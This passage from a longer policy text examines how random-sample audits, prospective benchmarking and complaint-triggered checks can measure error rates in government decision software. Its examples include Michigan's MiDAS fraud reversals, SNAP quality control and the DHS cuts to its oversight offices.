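Officials can also weaken the offices that receive complaints about them. In March 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, moved to dismiss roughly 300 people, nearly all the staff of three of its oversight offices. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated alleged abuses by the department's officers. The Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman heard detainees' complaints and inspected detention centres, and a third office helped people who had problems with their immigration applications. The department said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement.

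Congress had created all three offices by law, so the department could not abolish them on its own. Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights and two other organisations sued in April 2025, and the case went to Judge Reyes, who was also hearing the foreign student's case. The government told the court that it had not abolished the offices and planned to staff them again. This made the cuts harder to challenge, because a judge can tell whether an office exists much more easily than how many investigators it needs to do what the law requires.

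The three offices were particularly vulnerable because they belonged to the department they were supposed to watch. By contrast, the councils that the English local government ombudsman investigates can't dismiss its staff, though a minister who dislikes its findings can try to cut its budget. The Homeland Security cuts affected inspections as well as complaints, so the department weakened both a patrol and an alarm.

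If a detainee had access to a chatbot, it could translate his complaint and cite the right regulation, but it could not investigate what had happened to him.

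## Can random checks do what complaints cannot?

An overseer who receives more complaints than she can read can instead audit a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody contested. Legislators have preferred alarms to patrols like this one because patrols use up their own staff's time. Automation weakens that objection, since the number of decisions an auditor needs to check hardly depends on how many the agency makes.

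### Ten thousand out of ten million

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 of the invented agency's 10 million penalties at random and correctly decides whether each one was wrong. If the true error rate is 2%, she should find about 200 wrong penalties. With *n* checks and an error rate of *e*, her estimate will fall within

1.96 × √(*e* × (1 − *e*) ÷ *n*)

of the true rate in about 95% of samples. Here that margin is 0.27 percentage points, so she will usually get an answer between 1.73% and 2.27%. At an hour a check, the work would occupy five people for a year.

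The formula does not include the number of penalties the agency issues, so 10,000 checks would be just as precise if it issued 100 million. The total matters only when the sample is a large part of it. For an agency that made 20,000 decisions a year, the auditor would need about 6,700 checks, or a third of the total, to reach the same precision.

A much smaller sample could distinguish the two agencies in the earlier example, which received almost the same number of complaints even though one had a 2% error rate and the other 0.2%. If the auditor checks 1,000 random penalties from each agency, she should find about 20 errors at the worse one and two at the better one. To halve the margin of error, she has to check four times as many penalties.

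A random sample includes people who would never complain, such as the driver who wrongly assumes she was speeding and the taxpayer who doesn't know she is on a blacklist. If the auditor samples from all the cameras' readings, not just those that led to penalties, she can also find speeding drivers whom the agency wrongly let off.

### A fault that hits a hundred people

Random checks are poor at finding rare faults, as the badly installed camera in the small town showed, and even a sample of 10,000 helps only a little. If the camera wrongly penalises 100 people a year, each of them has a one-in-1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 10%. She would need to check about 295,000 penalties to have a 95% chance of including one. Even if she found one of the 100, it would be one of about 200 errors, and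 she might not realise that it had a separate cause.

A complaint may well reveal a small local fault before a random sample does. If each victim has only a 1% chance of complaining, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If each has a 10% chance, a complaint is almost certain. A random sample is better for measuring an error spread thinly across the country.

### Letting people decide some of the cases

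An audit checks decisions after the software has made them. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose prospective benchmarking, which starts earlier, when an agency adopts a tool. The agency would set aside a random group of new cases for people to decide without the tool, then compare the results.

For example, the US Social Security Administration uses software called Insight to flag possible mistakes in disability decisions. Under the proposal, the agency would switch Insight off for a random set of cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses risk scores to look for securities fraud. Its investigators would fully investigate some cases without seeing the scores.

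The cases have to be chosen at random because agencies otherwise compare groups that already differed. Social Security judged one tool, which groups similar cases together, by comparing branches that had volunteered to use it with branches that had refused. The branches that volunteered had fewer errors, but they may also have had more committed managers.

Engstrom and Ho want agencies to keep benchmarking after a tool is in use, because cases change over time and people learn how to fool the software. A government that buys its software from a contractor can also use the benchmark to hold the contractor to a standard, even if it can't see how the product works. Benchmarking also keeps some staff in practice at deciding cases themselves. The main drawback is that people in the set-aside group don't get whatever benefit the tool brings.

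When staff and software disagree about a case, someone still has to decide which was right. Suppose an agency runs the software silently on the set-aside cases, and the software is wrong in 2% of them while the staff are wrong in 1%. If they rarely make the same mistake, they will disagree on about 3% of the cases, and a third reviewer will have to settle each one. Nobody will notice the mistakes that staff and software share. Shared mistakes could easily occur when staff have learned the job from the tool and look only for the problems it flags, so Engstrom and Ho would include reviewers who did the work before the tool arrived.

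Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. Those who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the test cases to make the software look bad, and those who like the software may decide cases the way they expect it to. Engstrom and Ho suggest reviewing in teams, which makes it harder for one person to distort the result. They leave open how many cases an agency should set aside, how often it should repeat the test, and who would decide to shut a tool down.

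### Does due process require a measurement?

The US Constitution guarantees due process, which means the government must follow fair procedures before it takes someone's property, including many public benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court said judges should weigh three things when deciding which procedures are fair: how much the person stands to lose, how likely an error is and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interests, including what the safeguard would cost.

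In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can do this weighing without knowing the error rate. Suppose an extra check costs the agency $10 a case and catches every wrong $60 penalty. If 2% of penalties are wrong, the check saves drivers an average of $1.20 a case, and if 20% are wrong, it saves them $12. Courts do not simply compare sums of money, but a judge who doesn't know whether the rate is 2% or 20% can hardly say whether the check is worthwhile.

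They also argue that individual appeals do little to make a whole system accurate. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, takes the same view of challenges to single benefits decisions. The litigation over Michigan's fraud-detection software, MiDAS, supports this view. A federal court refused to let the victims sue as a class because their situations differed, which left four plaintiffs. An appeals court then held that the officials were immune, after a dispute largely about the content of the notices people had received. Much less of the litigation concerned how often the software was wrong or why nobody had designed it better.

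Ho and colleagues accept that no existing law explicitly requires agencies to compare their software with people, and that courts hesitate to order such tests. They also raise a good objection to their own proposal. Many agencies have never measured how often their staff are wrong, so a duty to test only software would penalise those that try to modernise. In response, they would adjust the amount of testing to the stakes, leave room for small pilots, and measure the human system as well. They would reserve the most demanding tests, such as field experiments and regular human review, for software that decides cases by itself. Their reading of current law is ambitious, but the point about error rates seems right whether or not a court ever adopts it.

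### Michigan rechecks its fraud findings

By August 2015 trained staff at Michigan's unemployment agency were again making every fraud finding, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), but most of MiDAS's old findings still stood. Journalists, a lawsuit and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed the state to re-examine them. In FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016), Levin credits the station's reporters with helping to uncover the problem.

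The agency and the US Department of Labor first reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (the 93% mentioned earlier), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Levin demanded a review of the rest. The plan for a full review was public by the time the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), in which it also promised to keep delaying collection from people with pending appeals.

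The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for cases from October 2013 to August 2015 that the accused person had not appealed.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | About 70% |

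People had resolved another 4,955 cases through appeals, about 7% of the total, so the review reached roughly thirteen times as many. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) puts the refunds at $20.8 million.

A small random check could have shown the agency early on that something was badly wrong. The computer made about 1,800 of these findings a month. If 85% were wrong from the start, a random check of 100 in the first month would probably have found an error rate between 78% and 92%, and one person could have done it in about three weeks. The agency needed the full review of 62,784 cases to refund everyone, but that review ended nearly four years after the first of these findings.

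The results also show why the cases to be reviewed must be chosen at random. The agency reversed 93% of the first 22,427 cases, and writers often apply that rate to everyone MiDAS accused, as Ho and colleagues do with a total of nearly 40,000. But if those cases were all among the computer's 40,195, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest. Either the first batch was not typical, or the agency judged the later cases more strictly. A random sample of 22,427 cases would almost certainly have given a rate within half a percentage point of the true one.

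The error rate also depends on what the agency counted as an error. In most of the reversed cases, the state had overpaid the person, but she had not meant to defraud anyone, so the accusation of fraud was wrong. An auditor who asked only whether the state had overpaid people would have found a much lower error rate. Likewise, an auditor who checked only the arithmetic in Robodebt would have passed thousands of unlawful debts.

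In the year to September 2016, judges who heard appeals reversed or modified 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions. Earlier, the overturn rate served as an upper limit for the error rate, on the assumption that people with wrong decisions are at least as likely to contest them as anyone else. Yet the agency reversed 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The two figures cover different kinds of cases judged by different people, so they don't disprove the assumption, but they are a good reason not to rely on it.

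### Refused food assistance

The American food assistance programme, SNAP, has a permanent check of this kind. The federal rules in eCFR's *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose* require every state to review a sample of households that receive benefits and a sample of "negative cases", where the state refused, suspended or ended a household's participation. Caseworkers make many of these decisions, but the check would suit software just as well, because reviewers examine refusals without waiting for anyone to appeal.

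The size of each sample depends on the state's caseload. The state writes its own sampling plan and submits it to the federal government for approval, according to eCFR. In Oklahoma, a reviewer at the state agency itself checks a random sample every month. The reviewer checks eligibility and looks for procedural mistakes in refusals and terminations, and staff then tell the county offices about the errors, according to State of Oklahoma's *Quality control*.

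Ho and colleagues report that states made nearly half of their food assistance refusals in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. Some of these errors were defective letters to people who were ineligible, so the share of refused people who should have received assistance was lower. Still, a defective letter can stop someone from appealing, so it makes sense to count it as an error. By comparison, New Mexico's goal for 2025 was an error rate of 1% or lower, according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*.

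States have stronger reasons to worry about what they pay out. According to FOX 5 New York's *USDA*, states check about 50,000 household files a year for payments that are too high or too low, and federal staff recheck about half of them. USDA, the department that runs the programme, says a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of its residents' benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027. States report mistakes in refusals separately from that rate, so a state could lower its risk of a charge by turning down doubtful applicants. Prendergast's officials granted benefits too readily because people don't complain about benefits they shouldn't have received. An audit that penalises payment errors more heavily than mistaken refusals could push caseworkers to refuse too readily.

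### Can people judge a machine's decisions?

A random check depends on the judgment of the person who reviews the sample. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government software and concluded that most of the evidence is against these policies. People tend to defer to a computer even after training and instructions to check it. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Explaining how the software reached its answer can also make people trust wrong answers more.

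When people overrule the software, they often make the decision worse. American judges frequently rejected a program's advice to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. But Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of their software's mistakes. Michigan's experience is closer to the general pattern, since the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had also handled.

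Green writes about officials who have to accept or reject the software's answer on the spot. An auditor can take more time and can judge the case without seeing the software's decision, which leaves her nothing to defer to. But she will still make mistakes, and a larger sample does not remove them.

Suppose auditors miss 30% of the wrong penalties and mistakenly condemn 1% of the correct ones. If the true error rate is 2%, they will report about 2.4%, which is close. If the true rate is 0.2%, they will report about 1.1%, more than five times too high. Correct penalties are so numerous that condemning even 1% of them can produce more false findings than there are real errors.

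The overseer can correct for this if she knows how often her auditors are wrong. If they report an error rate of *m*, miss a share *s* of the real errors and condemn a share *f* of the correct decisions, the true rate is

(*m* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *s* − *f*).

To find *s* and *f*, she can slip cases with known answers into the auditors' work without telling them which ones they are.

The US tax authority's telephone help line has had a similar test for decades. In 1978 a congressional committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to check the line's accuracy, and test callers got the right answer about 87% of the time. The tax authority objected to the design of the GAO's later tests, and in 1988 it built its own system of test calls, which the GAO found reliable the following year. By 2023 the tax authority was reporting that about 90% of its answers on tax law were correct. The test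 covered staff and machines together, which is useful because a good program can still fail if the staff use it badly.

### Who draws the sample, and who has to act on it?

An agency that controls the sample can make itself look better without falsifying any result. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 sampled penalties are wrong, and the agency says it cannot find the records for 150 of those. Only 1.5% of the files are missing, but the measured error rate falls from 2% to about 0.5%. The SNAP rules guard against one version of this. According to eCFR, a state may not leave a refusal out of its results merely because it ran out of time to review the case, unless the federal government agreed beforehand. A stricter rule would count every missing file as an error, which seems fair when the agency has demanded money and cannot show why.

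The list an auditor samples from matters as much as how the sample is drawn. New York City's auditors, for example, sampled only speeding events that the contractor had already rejected, so they could not tell from the sample how many penalties were wrong.

An agency can also change how its performance is measured. Engstrom and Ho recall that the Californian city of Sunnyvale, once a national model for measuring government performance, reweighted its index when the score dropped, then abandoned the index when that did not help. Engstrom and Ho doubt that agencies will volunteer to test their own software, since officials prefer to announce successes. Penalty revenue can add to the reluctance. Michigan's unemployment penalty fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the state's budget.

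So an outside body should draw the sample, and someone must be required to act on the result. Green proposes that an agency publish evidence that its software and any human supervision of it work before the public decides whether to allow its use. Engstrom worries that a one-time review misses what happens as a system develops, and that compliance can become a formality. A repeated check with a fixed consequence would address at least the first concern.

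Suppose the law allows an error rate of 1%, and the overseer checks 1,000 random penalties a month and suspends the software if she finds 17 or more wrong. An agency with a true error rate of 2% has about a 78% chance of suspension in the first month and only about a 5% chance of avoiding it for two months. An agency exactly at the limit has about a 3% chance of failing in any month, but more than a quarter of such agencies would fail at least once in a year. The suspension should therefore be temporary, while a larger sample is checked to determine whether the agency exceeds the limit. If the law sets no number in advance, the agency and its critics will see the result first and then argue about how many errors are too many.

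Somebody with power over the budget may be enough to force more testing. In 1989 the tax authority began testing a program that guided its telephone staff through the questions to ask, and early results suggested that it improved accuracy by 21%. The GAO found that the tax authority had not checked whether staff were using the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office then refused further money until the program had been tested more.

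### When a complaint sets off a sample

Complaints and samples work well together because an auditor can use a complaint to decide where to look. Suppose the invented agency has 5,000 cameras that each issue 2,000 penalties a year, and the faulty one wrongly penalises 100 people. A random sample of 10,000 penalties from all the cameras has about a 10% chance of including any of the wrongful ones. If a complaint leads the auditor to check 100 random penalties from the faulty camera, the chance is over 99%.

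She cannot do this after every complaint. In the earlier example, the agency received 2,000 valid complaints a year. If these are scattered at random across the cameras, about a third of the cameras will receive at least one, even if they have no special fault. The table shows what happens if she waits for one, three or five valid complaints before checking 100 penalties from a camera.

| Valid complaints needed | Checks spent on cameras with no special fault | Chance of catching the fault if 10% of its victims complain | Chance if 1% complain |
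|---|---|---|---|
| One | About 165,000 | 99% | 75% |
| Three | About 4,000 | 99% | 17% |
| Five | About 30 | 97% | 1% |

A threshold of three complaints works well for a fault that drivers easily notice, such as a camera that photographs the wrong car, but badly for a camera that slightly overstates speeds, since few drivers will recognise the mistake. The threshold would also favour areas where people complain readily. An overseer could lower it where she knows few people complain, or combine complaints about neighbouring cameras.

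She would still need a general sample to estimate the national error rate, because the cameras that attract complaints are not typical. If she can make 10,000 checks, she could spend 4,000 on cameras with three or more valid complaints and 6,000 on penalties chosen at random nationwide. The margin of error on her national estimate would be 0.35 percentage points, only slightly more than the 0.27 she would get by choosing all 10,000 at random.

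The general sample can also help her interpret the complaints by letting her estimate what share of victims complain, which she could not do without a sample. If she finds 200 wrong penalties in a sample of 10,000 and two of those drivers had complained, she can estimate that about 1% of victims complain, though the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

Governments have so far combined the two methods mostly by improvising. Michigan reviewed its old cases after a lawsuit, news reports and a congressman's demands. The tests of the tax help line grew out of congressional scrutiny, which taxpayers' complaints often prompt. In Missouri, people sued after the state refused them food assistance for missing interviews that its understaffed offices had made almost impossible to arrange. In 2024 the judge ordered the state to measure and report how long callers waited and what share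 of its refusals were for missed interviews. Each time, somebody first had to persuade a court, a legislature or the agency that measuring was worthwhile. If three upheld complaints about one camera automatically triggered a random check, the next complainant would not have to make that case.
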